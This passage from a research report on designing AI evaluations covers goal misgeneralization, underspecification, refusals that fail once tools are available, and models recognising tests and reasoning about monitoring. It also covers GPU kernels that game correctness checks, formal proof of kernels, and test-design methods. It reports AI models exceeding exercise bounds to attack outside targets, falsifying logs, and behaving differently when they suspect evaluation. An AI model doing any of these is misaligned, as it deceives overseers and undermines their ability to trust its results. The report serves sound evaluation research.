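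The obstacles and difficulty varied widely between levels, but the coin was always at the end. An agent that had learned to run right would therefore do as well on any number of new levels as one that had learned to collect coins.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. To test whether it had learned to pursue the coin or the end of the level, they then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the far end, but it generally ran past the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

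The score on such a test can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level and an agent that ignores coins still collects many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Placing every coin off the direct route would make it much easier to tell whether an agent is seeking the coin.

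When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the moved coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a different group, reports that an agent learned to reach coins anywhere after training with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level.

Moving the coin did not show exactly which cue the original agent followed, because "run right" and "go to the end wall" also lead to the same behavior on every ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

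### Why cases from the same source cannot separate cue from goal

If following the cue and following the goal lead to the same actions on every case the source can produce, the chance q of catching the cue-follower is zero. A source that only occasionally breaks the link is not much better if the evaluator looks at the average score. By the replication's figures, an agent that ignores coins misses about 45% of the moved ones. If 2% of the test levels have a moved coin, ignoring it lowers the agent's average score by about 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily go undetected in a test on 1,000 levels. A difference that small can still affect training because training runs for 200 million steps. An evaluator has to score the levels with moved coins separately.

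According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Some cue must correlate with the reward in training but not in the new setting, and training must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills. Without that variety, the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves and fails on anything new. Varying everything except the coin's position therefore helps to produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer a cue that is easier to learn than the goal, or one that turns up more often than the reward.

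Slightly weakening the link between a cue and the goal during training is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put cheese in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. So the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule for how much variation training needs.

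The cue can also be a relation between two quantities. In another game, the agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Every training level had keys and chests in varying positions, so a list of the objects would not have shown that their ratio was fixed.

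Sometimes the training examples leave the goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is an error only if the specification defines lines as the goal.

### Models that tie on held-out data

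In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the same ambiguity in models for practical use. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those models may still behave very differently on data from other sources.

Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

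β − 1/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 5, the rate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per day. With β = 0.15 and D = 20, it is 0.15 − 0.05, which is also 0.1. Case counts from the first weeks cannot tell these two forecasts apart, whether the forecaster uses the counts for fitting or holds some back for testing. Yet in the standard model, infections peak at about 6% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second.

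D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary held-out images from the ImageNet collection and on altered versions:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
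| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The spread in scores across copies is better evidence of underspecification than the lower averages, which could just mean the altered images are harder. Copies that scored almost the same on ordinary images differed clearly on pixelated ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on altered ones.

A similar test with the language model BERT shows that reliance on a cue can vary between models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are, and their scores on the standard test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. They then had the versions compare sentences about a doctor or another professional with the same sentences about a man or a woman. The correlation between these judgments and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and 0.3 in others.

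The evidence from medicine is less clear-cut. The performance of ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of uneven accuracy across skin types in ten models that classify skin conditions, but they describe that analysis as exploratory.

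They distinguish underspecification from cases where the cue helps on the training data. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so the most accurate model for those images would use them, and any model trained well on them would probably have the same fault. When the training process is underspecified, one trained model may pass a stress test that another fails, so the evaluator has to test the particular model that people will use, and test again after retraining.

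### How many settings are enough

Theorists have asked how many settings, or *environments*, a learning method must see before it can tell reliable features from cues. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the training method of that name, which looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment. The paper's guarantee for linear models requires a very large number of environments, but two were often enough in its experiments.

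Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold in a simple model. Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1. Some of its features have the same relation to the label everywhere. Another d features are unreliable: their averages are y times a list of numbers that changes from one environment to the next. If E is the number of training environments, the method is certain to ignore the unreliable features only when

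E > d.

With d or fewer environments, the method's best solution uses some of the unreliable features and makes fewer errors in training than the right solution.

For example, suppose two unreliable features have averages for y = 1 of 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in the other, with equal noise throughout. Each feature changes between environments, but their sum averages 4 in both, so the method treats the sum as reliable. A third environment with averages of 1 and 1 would reveal the error because the sum drops to 2, but one with averages of 2 and 2 would leave the sum at 4. The theorem excludes such coincidences, but an evaluator who picks similar environments may encounter them.

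The result rests on the strong assumptions that the data are a linear function of the features, with normally distributed noise, and that the method has unlimited examples from each environment, each labeled with its environment. For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that matches the right solution on almost all of the training data but relies on the cues in environments unlike the training ones. Preventing this would take training environments that roughly cover the whole range of possible ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a case in which a restricted form of the method selects the same wrong model no matter how many environments from a limited range the researchers add.

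The theorem concerns what a method learns in training, so it does not mean that an evaluator needs more than d test environments, and in the example one is enough. Reversing the signs of the first environment's averages, to −1 and −3, changes their sum from 4 to −4, and a model that relies on the sum performs much worse. The same reversal would expose any linear model that gained from the unreliable features in that environment, even if the evaluator did not know which combination of them the model used.

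But the evaluator has to know which features should not matter and be able to reverse them together. An evaluator who can only collect environments as they occur has the same counting problem as the learner, because with d or fewer environments, there can always be a combination of cues that looks equally good in all of them. The result supports choosing test settings that break suspected cues, but since nobody knows what d is for a language model, it can't be used to work out how many settings are needed.

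### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Developers have mostly trained and tested language models' refusals in written conversation, so the chat format could act as a cue. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over when a model can also act. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version is an ordinary chat message, and another lets the model call tools, for instance to start a wire transfer or change a student's grade. They used fixed rules to determine whether a call was unsafe.

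Their main measure covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and gives the share of those that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

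Qwen would have ranked as one of the two safest models in a test of chat alone. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The comparison changes the wording as well as the tools, because the prompts in the second version ask for particular tools by name. Even in chat, a model might refuse a request worded one way and comply when it is worded another way. Gupta and colleagues wrote two wordings of each request, so comparing the two in chat would show how much of the gap comes from wording.

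Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same requests to transfer money, with and without a tool for making the transfer, under a limit of $1,000 per transaction. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With it, the model broke or tried to break them in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. With the tool, Mistral 7B kept to the rules in every plain request but failed to in 76% of ambiguous ones. Neither plain requests with the tool nor ambiguous requests without it would have revealed Mistral's problem.

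The abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but Mistral's violation rates in text were 2% to 18% for three kinds of request. The two conditions also measure different things, since the worst a model without tools can do is give bad advice. Both models are several generations old, and the experiment covers one task. The experiment is good evidence that access to tools can matter, but weak evidence of how much it matters in current models.

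Training on refusals in chat sometimes carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that three models trained on plain-text refusals made fewer harmful tool calls and kept making harmless ones. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, also made fewer harmful calls but stopped making many harmless ones. Each result comes from a single training run, and D'Amour and colleagues' findings suggest that another run could give a different result.

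### Varying the scenario

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so evaluators now use language models to produce many of them. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model acts as an auditor and holds a long conversation with the model under test, while another model judges the result. According to an unofficial summary, *Petri*, the auditor can change its messages, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the available tools, and the course of the conversation, which it can rewind to try another direction. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 starting scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, describes 38 scales on which the judge can score a conversation.

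Other evaluators vary social pressure. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), some scenarios continue only if the model's first reply meets a condition. In one example, the model criticises a flawed business plan, and the user then claims experience at a startup accelerator. The model fails if it withdraws the criticism because of this claim, without new evidence, even though it would have passed a test that ended after its first reply.

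Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, varied how strongly a prompt stated the model's goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, has further comparisons, including one by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and recorded how often Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Each row in the table measures a different kind of misconduct, so only the two rates within a row are comparable:

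| Change to the prompt | Model | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the goal strongly instead of weakly | GPT-5 | 3.4% | 21% |
| Rules out internet access explicitly | GPT-6 Astra | 12.0% | 0.4% |
| Says when to ask the user for approval | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Says when to ask the user for approval | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The first row comes from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* and covers a test in which the model could falsify a log. In the institute's exercises, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. An evaluator who always ruled it out would have seen almost none of this behaviour, but real users often leave out such limits.

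Model-written scenarios can vary in all these ways and still all look unlike real use, because another model usually invents the user, the files and the tools' replies. People rated the scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* 4.10 out of 5 for realism, but that rating does not measure whether a language model could recognise them as tests.

### Apparent realism as an axis

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how recognisable common tests are. They gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. They also checked how often the original model discussed, in its written reasoning, how someone would grade or monitor it.

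For comparison, they used real conversations and a method they call *simulated deployment*, which takes a real conversation with identifying details removed, cuts it off after a user message, and has the model under test write the next reply.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
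| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 1.46% |

Looking like a test barely varies across the traditional tests, so a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass nearly all of them. The figures do not show that GPT-5.2 is such a model, because a model can recognise a test when asked without acting on that recognition. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the AIME problems also rarely mentioned grading.

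Newer models' reasoning often mentions testing. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra and found signs in its reasoning that it recognised the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 showed such signs in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, partly because Apollo had so little time to test it. OpenAI compares such results to those from a contaminated benchmark.

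There is less evidence on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. OpenAI used a monitoring model to look for runs in which Astra behaved well and its reasoning suggested that possible oversight was the reason. The monitor flagged some runs, but OpenAI cautions that the monitor's interpretation of the reasoning does not establish why Astra behaved well.

OpenAI's simulated deployment of Astra as a coding agent allows a rough check of whether better conduct depends on awareness of being evaluated. Over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning showed such awareness more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, the reduction was about 57%. The improvement therefore does not seem to depend on awareness that the models state in their reasoning.

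Unspoken awareness could still matter. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model does not always say when it is aware of being evaluated. Petri's scale for this awareness, reproduced in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), depends on what the model says, so a low score cannot rule out unspoken awareness.

A more direct approach is to make the same kind of test more realistic and see whether conduct changes. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. The audits' realism win rate, which measures how hard they are for a judge to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is some evidence that recognising a test has little effect on reward hacking. However, a win rate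 of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the two apart, so even the improved audits were often recognisable.

The effect can also go in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a UK AISI study, distinguishes two conclusions a model may reach in its reasoning. A model that concludes the computers it can reach are simulated may take risks because nothing real is at stake, so the test overstates misconduct. The model may instead behave better than usual if it concludes that someone is testing its conduct, in which case the test understates misconduct. A single realism score would mix these two effects. Most of the models in the study considered in a majority of runs whether internet services were simulated.

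Simulated deployment reduces both problems by starting from real conversations, and can predict how conduct will change after release. For types of misconduct whose rate changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues' method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7. But their estimate for one behaviour in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not match the real system closely enough.

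The method also covers only situations like those that have already occurred. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models, so the task itself may lead a model to suspect a test, even with realistic details. Evaluators can still vary the signs of testing in such a task, but they have no real deployment data to compare the results with.

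## What the specification allows a test to vary, and when proof can replace testing

A test that varies an axis is fair only if a correct solution has to handle the variation. Researchers who test GPU kernels disagree about whether a correct kernel has to handle new input shapes. In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues changed the input values but kept every shape fixed. Shah and Shrestha count a kernel as faulty if it fails at a new shape. Sarkar's tests imply the same view, since they run kernels at sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025.

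### Why fast kernels fix their sizes

Zhang and colleagues argue that kernels get their speed largely from sizes known in advance. In their example, an image layer produces 64 channels (separate maps of features). Five more operations follow, ending with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of the channels' exponentials. GPT-5.5's kernel loops over the channels with a limit of 64. Because that limit is fixed in the code, the compiler can *unroll* the loop, writing out all 64 steps in a row. This saves the work of managing the loop and lets the compiler keep intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

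The example doesn't show how much of that speed comes from the fixed limit. The kernel also merges the five operations into one pass, which reduces reads and writes to main memory for any number of channels. Zhang and colleagues give no timing for a version with a variable limit. A program can compile a separate version for each size it needs, as Triton's softmax tutorial does with its block sizes. Still, compiling takes time, and an engineer who needs only one size has no reason to support others.

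### Refusing a size or getting it wrong

GPT-5.5's kernel processes at most 64 channels, stopping early if there are fewer. If there are 128 channels and all of them hold 0 before the last operation, the right answer is ln 128, or about 4.85. The kernel returns ln 64, or about 4.16, without any warning. A single check before the launch could raise an error instead, with almost no loss of speed.

Whether either version is correct depends on the specification:

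| What the specification promises | Kernel that refuses 128 channels | Kernel that ignores the extra 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at 64 channels | Correct | Correct |
| Right answers at 64 channels, and an error at unsupported sizes | Correct | Wrong |
| Right answers at every size PyTorch accepts | Wrong | Wrong |

Zhang and colleagues assume the first row, while Shah and Shrestha assume the last because the kernels they audited were advertised as drop-in replacements for particular PyTorch modules. Each verdict follows from its own assumption, so more testing can't settle the dispute.

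A kernel that refuses a shape with an error message lets the user fall back on PyTorch, while a wrong number passes unnoticed into the rest of the model. When Shah and Shrestha add shape failures to their strictest count, raising it from 39.5% to 41.1% of kernels, they include only kernels that refuse a shape, because someone could blame a wrong number on the tolerance. This makes the count hard to dispute, but it leaves out the more harmful failures.

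Zhang and colleagues fix shapes but vary values. They say that exploiting a known shape is ordinary optimisation, while exploiting known values has no legitimate purpose. The claim about values is too strong, because a softmax kernel whose inputs always lie between 0 and 1 can safely skip the step that prevents overflow. A better reason to treat shapes and values differently is that engineers usually know the number of channels when they design a network, but the values change with every input. Batch size and text length often change too, so fixing those is harder to justify.

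Shah and Shrestha are not entirely consistent either, because they require each kernel to handle only the number formats it declares but don't let it declare its shape.

### The promise comes before the score

Let V again be the set of valid inputs and S the set that the generator can produce. A fair check requires every input in S to belong to V, because an error on an input outside V is a false alarm. An evaluator may therefore vary an axis only as far as the specification requires correct behaviour. For the check to be thorough, S must also vary each axis as widely as V does.

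In the example, the task normalises the channels in 16 groups, so the number of channels must be a multiple of 16. If the specification requires correct answers for up to 64 channels, then 16, 32, 48 and 64 are all fair tests, but 80 is not.

The evaluator has to fix V before seeing any scores. Otherwise, a defender of any solution g could choose

V′ = {x in V : g(x) = f(x)}.

g is right on all of V′ by construction, even if g is a lookup table. A critic could just as easily widen V afterwards until a sound specialised kernel failed.

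One of Shah and Shrestha's own kernels failed the shape test because it did not check that two channel counts matched. They added the check to both the kernel and the reference program. Their rules ignore any input that the reference refuses, so the verdict changed from a failure to "not applicable". They disclose the change, and it seems reasonable because mismatched channels have no defined result. But in the end the shape test did not apply to six of their seven kernels, so the lack of failures among those six is not evidence that they handle new shapes.

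*Kernel Contracts* (2026), the taxonomy on which Shah and Shrestha based their tests, proposes a format for such promises. Each contract states, among other things, its scope, the conditions the input and output must meet, and the tolerance. The format also requires two example kernels for each contract. One conforms, which shows that the contract can be met, and the other violates the contract but passes basic tests, which shows that the contract requires more than those tests check.

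### Where the promise is unclear

Many specifications don't mention NaN. Zhang and colleagues mostly excuse kernels that mishandle it, but Shah and Shrestha argue that the reference program defines the contract, so a replacement must return NaN wherever the reference does. For such specifications, an evaluator can still run NaN tests and report the results separately, so that readers who reject Shah and Shrestha's argument can exclude them.

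A test that treats everything the reference program does as a requirement also rejects good kernels. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, describe a textbook matrix-vector kernel that fails KernelBench's test because its largest error is 53.5. The kernel adds about a million products from left to right, while PyTorch adds them in a different order and so rounds differently.

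If the inputs are the benchmark's usual random numbers between 0 and 1, each correct output is about 262,000 and the error is about 0.02%, twice what the test allows. If the correct outputs are of order one, as reported, the relative error would be enormous. Adding the same products with a method that corrects for rounding reduced the difference to about 0.03. Whether the first kernel is wrong depends on how much accuracy the specification requires.

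A task can also be inconsistent. One KernelBench task defines an image model with a default width of 512 but tests it at 128. GPT-5.5's kernel adds at most 128 terms, so at the default width it would drop three-quarters of the terms in each sum. The two models that judged the code classified the kernel as a hack because Zhang and colleagues had instructed them to check for correctness on arbitrary inputs. Zhang and colleagues then cleared it because it is correct at the tested width. Stating in the task which width counts would have prevented the disagreement.

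KernelBench's prompt adds to the confusion by including the generator's code, which reveals a range of values that the solver can exploit. When Zhang and colleagues left this code out to retest the four hacked tasks, they also withheld the exact sizes, which they say fast kernels need. An evaluator could instead state the sizes and the full range of valid values, and hide only the generator. The solver could then specialise for the stated sizes and would have no reason to think that negative numbers were invalid.

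### Proving a kernel correct for every value

Even a test that varies every promised axis only samples from V. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a kernel could compute softmax correctly except when a particular hidden value appears in the input. Random tests would almost certainly miss this error, but a proof covering every input would catch it.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prove a finished kernel equivalent to its PyTorch program. The system translates the kernel into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It then requires a proof that no two threads interfere with each other's data. Next, a language model divides the kernel into segments and proves that together they match the original code. Finally, the model proves that the segments compute the same function as the PyTorch program. If the model makes a mistake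 in a proof, Lean rejects it.

For an input size fixed in advance, the theorem says:

for every input x of that size, the kernel finishes and g(x) = f(x).

The disagreement region therefore contains no inputs of that size, provided the arithmetic is exact. The researchers tested LARK on one fixed kernel for each of twelve single operations, such as ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication. They repeated this in three languages: CUDA, PTX (NVIDIA's lower-level instructions) and HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA). The table gives the number of kernels that each model proved correct:

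| Model writing the proofs | PTX | CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

On five longer tasks, including two forms of attention, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five PTX kernels correct and GLM 5.3 proved one. LARK also rejected all 42 deliberately broken kernels.

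These rates measure how well models write proofs, and a failed proof does not mean the kernel is wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed to prove seven PTX kernels that GLM 5.3 proved correct. LARK would therefore raise many false alarms if it were used as a pass-or-fail check with a weak prover. It is also expensive, at about $73 per proved kernel with GLM 5.3.

Martínez and Sorensen had models write each kernel together with its proof in Kuiper, a language that checks the proof before it produces CUDA code. Claude models wrote almost all of the code, and a person planned and reviewed the work. They produced a verified kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks.

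Kuiper's proofs can cover many sizes at once. For example, the published specification for mean squared error applies to arrays of any length n. The researchers say their kernels are not yet as fast as hand-tuned code, whereas LARK's verified PTX kernels were on average 5.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. This is consistent with the argument that fixing sizes makes kernels faster, but the two projects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

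### What the proof does not cover

LARK's theorem gives mixed results when applied by hand to faulty or disputed kernels from earlier sections:

| Kernel | Is the theorem true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax that returns only zeros | No | The theorem has no tolerance to hide the error |
| Hinge loss that reads the wrong target | No | It covers predictions that depend on the targets |
| Softmax that pads with zeros, at length 16,384 | Yes | A power of two leaves no padding |
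| Variance as the mean of squares minus the squared mean | Yes | The formula is right in exact arithmetic |
| Sum of 4,096 ones with a 16-bit running total | Yes | The theorem ignores rounding |
| Cumulative product that stops at zero | Yes | The theorem leaves out NaN and infinity |

The padded softmax is another problem caused by holding an axis fixed. LARK covers every value at a length of 16,384 but does not cover a length of 16,383. It also cannot settle the dispute over shapes, because it would accept the 64-channel loop at 64 channels.

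Most of Kuiper's proofs don't limit rounding error either, because the specification requires only that the output approximate the ideal result. The matrix-vector kernel that was off by 53.5 meets the same specification as the more accurate version. For simple operations such as ReLU, Kuiper proves exact equality, so a proof can replace tests of different values. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 such tasks in their text, but their table marks 22. Sums and products still need numerical tests, which LARK runs separately.

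A proof can also leave out difficult inputs through its preconditions. LARK proved nine of ten kernels taken from widely used open-source projects, but only after the researchers had adapted them. One kernel, from the language-model server vLLM, originally chose between two methods depending on how its data lay in memory. The adapted version keeps only the method for aligned data, so the proof would miss a fault in the other method.

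The tenth kernel failed because one thread may read a number while another is writing it. The kernel discards that number, so its output is still correct, and the kernel is wrong only if the specification forbids such races.

If no input meets the preconditions, the theorem is *vacuous*, meaning it is true of any kernel. LARK prevents this by fixing the preconditions before it receives the kernel and proving that every input can meet them. The theorem may still cover only a narrow range of inputs.

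A proof about the kernel doesn't cover problems in the code around it. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut is in the Python code that decides whether to call the kernel, so a proof about the kernel could succeed even though the shortcut skips it. Martínez and Sorensen had a similar problem when their agents wrote connecting code that bypassed the verified kernel. They banned this and had a person review the connecting code.

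Someone also has to check the specification. In LARK, a language model can write the formal version of the PyTorch program, and the researchers test it against PyTorch on random inputs. If those inputs all have some property in common, a wrong specification could pass for the same reasons as a wrong kernel. In Kuiper, the specification for mean squared error allows the kernel to overwrite its array of predictions, which PyTorch leaves unchanged.

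Some specifications are so weak that a trivial program satisfies them. According to Martínez and Sorensen, an earlier system called ProofWright proved 74% of KernelBench's single-operation kernels free of memory errors and races, but proved only 14% equivalent to the reference. A kernel that fills its output with zeros can easily be free of memory errors and races. Even a proof of full equivalence doesn't rule out such a kernel if the task itself is trivial. One of the three zero-output tasks that Zhang and colleagues dropped replaces every positive number with 0 and then every negative number with 0, so a kernel that returns only zeros could be proved equivalent to the reference.

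An evaluator can look for weak specifications by checking whether zeros, a constant or a copy of the input would satisfy them. In the softmax example described earlier, a constant satisfied three of the four conditions.

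## A procedure for choosing the axes on a limited budget

A specification usually allows far more variation than an evaluator can afford to test. Six steps help to decide which variation is worth paying for:

1. List the axes that the specification mentions or implies, with a few settings for each.
2. Write wrong solutions on purpose, and confirm that the check rejects them all and passes a correct one.
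3. Run trivial solutions that make no attempt at the task.
4. Choose a small set of tests that covers combinations of settings.
5. Measure how much each axis changes the results, and use that to spend what is left of the budget.
6. Report which axes stayed fixed.

### Listing the axes

*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes how to turn a written specification into a list of tests. The tester marks every phrase that describes how the program's behaviour depends on a property of its input or surroundings. Each property becomes a *category*, which this report calls an axis. The tester then divides each category into *choices*, which are groups of values that the program should treat alike. For a sorting program, the categories include the array's size, the type of its elements and the position of the largest one. Choices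 for the size might be 0, 1, 2 to 100, and over 100. A tester who knows that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 would add sizes below, at and above 256.

Their main example is a command that searches a file for a pattern. It has seven categories with two to four choices each, which makes 1,944 combinations. Many are contradictory, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks, and ruling these out leaves 678. Some choices, such as a missing file, cause the same error regardless of the other input. Testing each of those only once reduces the total to 125, and doing the same for three unusual choices reduces it to 40.

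The last cut relies on the tester's judgment that the three choices do not interact with anything else, and that judgment can be wrong. For example, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel fails only on negative numbers at one shape, so a single test of negative numbers at another shape would miss the failure.

Ostrand and Balcer's colleagues used the method on 91 procedures of a version-control system. Their 1,022 tests found 39 faults. A separate team then found 19 more in the code, so the tests had missed about a third of the 58 faults found in total.

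The method also depends on the tester noticing every axis. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2004), in *On the Identification of Categories and Choices for Specification-Based Test Case Generation*, gave students three specifications. On the simplest, only one student in 48 missed a category. On a real specification from an airline caterer, all 44 students missed at least one, with an average of 3.6. Professional testers might do better, although most of the postgraduates in that group had worked in IT. Pooling lists from several people is an easy remedy, as long as they don't all overlook the same axis.

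Language models can draft the list too. In *LLM Based Input Space Partitioning Testing for Library APIs* (2025), a model divided the inputs of a function that raises one complex number to the power of another. It separated non-negative real bases from all others, which matched a condition in the function's code. The model should be given the specification. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), tests written from a full specification, one per rule, did better than tests written from a short ticket and an instruction to try edge cases. The improvement came from the specification's content rather than the division into rules.

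Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks can suggest further axes. For randomly generated inputs, it lists data types, memory layouts and value ranges, and it requires inputs that affect the output. They note that testing ReLU on only negative numbers is uninformative, because every correct output is zero. Negative numbers exposed a fault in GPT-5.5's kernel, but a ReLU kernel that always returns zeros would pass a test that used only negative numbers, so the list of settings should include arrays that mix positive and negative numbers.

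An evaluator who already has a set of tests can sort them by setting to find the gaps. *TAI3* (2025) does this for agents that use tools. It uses GPT-4o to sort the inputs in existing test cases into valid, invalid and underspecified, and counts how many cases contain each kind.

### Writing wrong solutions on purpose

Even a long list of axes can omit one that would expose a faulty solution. The evaluator can look for such gaps by running the evaluation on solutions known to be wrong, which shows only how well it catches those particular solutions.

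*Mutation testing* produces wrong solutions automatically by making small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤. Each changed program is a *mutant*, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Mutants resemble accidental mistakes, so an evaluator of generated code should also write some solutions by hand that take deliberate shortcuts.

To test their verifier, Shah and Shrestha wrote nineteen broken kernels, each with one trick. Some return their input, store an old answer, work at only one shape, or turn an infinity into a finite number. The verifier has to reject all nineteen and also pass a correct kernel, because otherwise a verifier that rejected everything would qualify.

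*Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a student project that repeats this kind of test. The project's "offline auditors" run correct, broken and deceptive cases through its two verifiers and count each verifier's misses and false alarms. The write-up gives no results from these audits, so it supports the design but doesn't show that it works.

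The list of axes can itself supply wrong solutions. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) takes a hidden input, resets one axis to the value it has in the public example, and runs the reference program on the altered input. The result is the answer that a solution would give if it ignored that axis:

g(x) = f(x with axis a reset to its public value).

The benchmark's verifier rejected all 9,901 answers of this kind. An evaluator can produce such answers for any axis that can change independently of the others, but they do not represent solutions that work at some settings of an axis and fail at others.

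Evaluators can also use wrong solutions to decide how many random tests to run. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes a tool that grades students' programs. For a function that checks whether three numbers are strictly increasing, the tool needed 21 random tests to expose nine mutants. The right number depends on how the test inputs are generated, because a mutant with ≤ in place of < is wrong only when two neighbouring numbers are equal, which random 32-bit integers almost never are.

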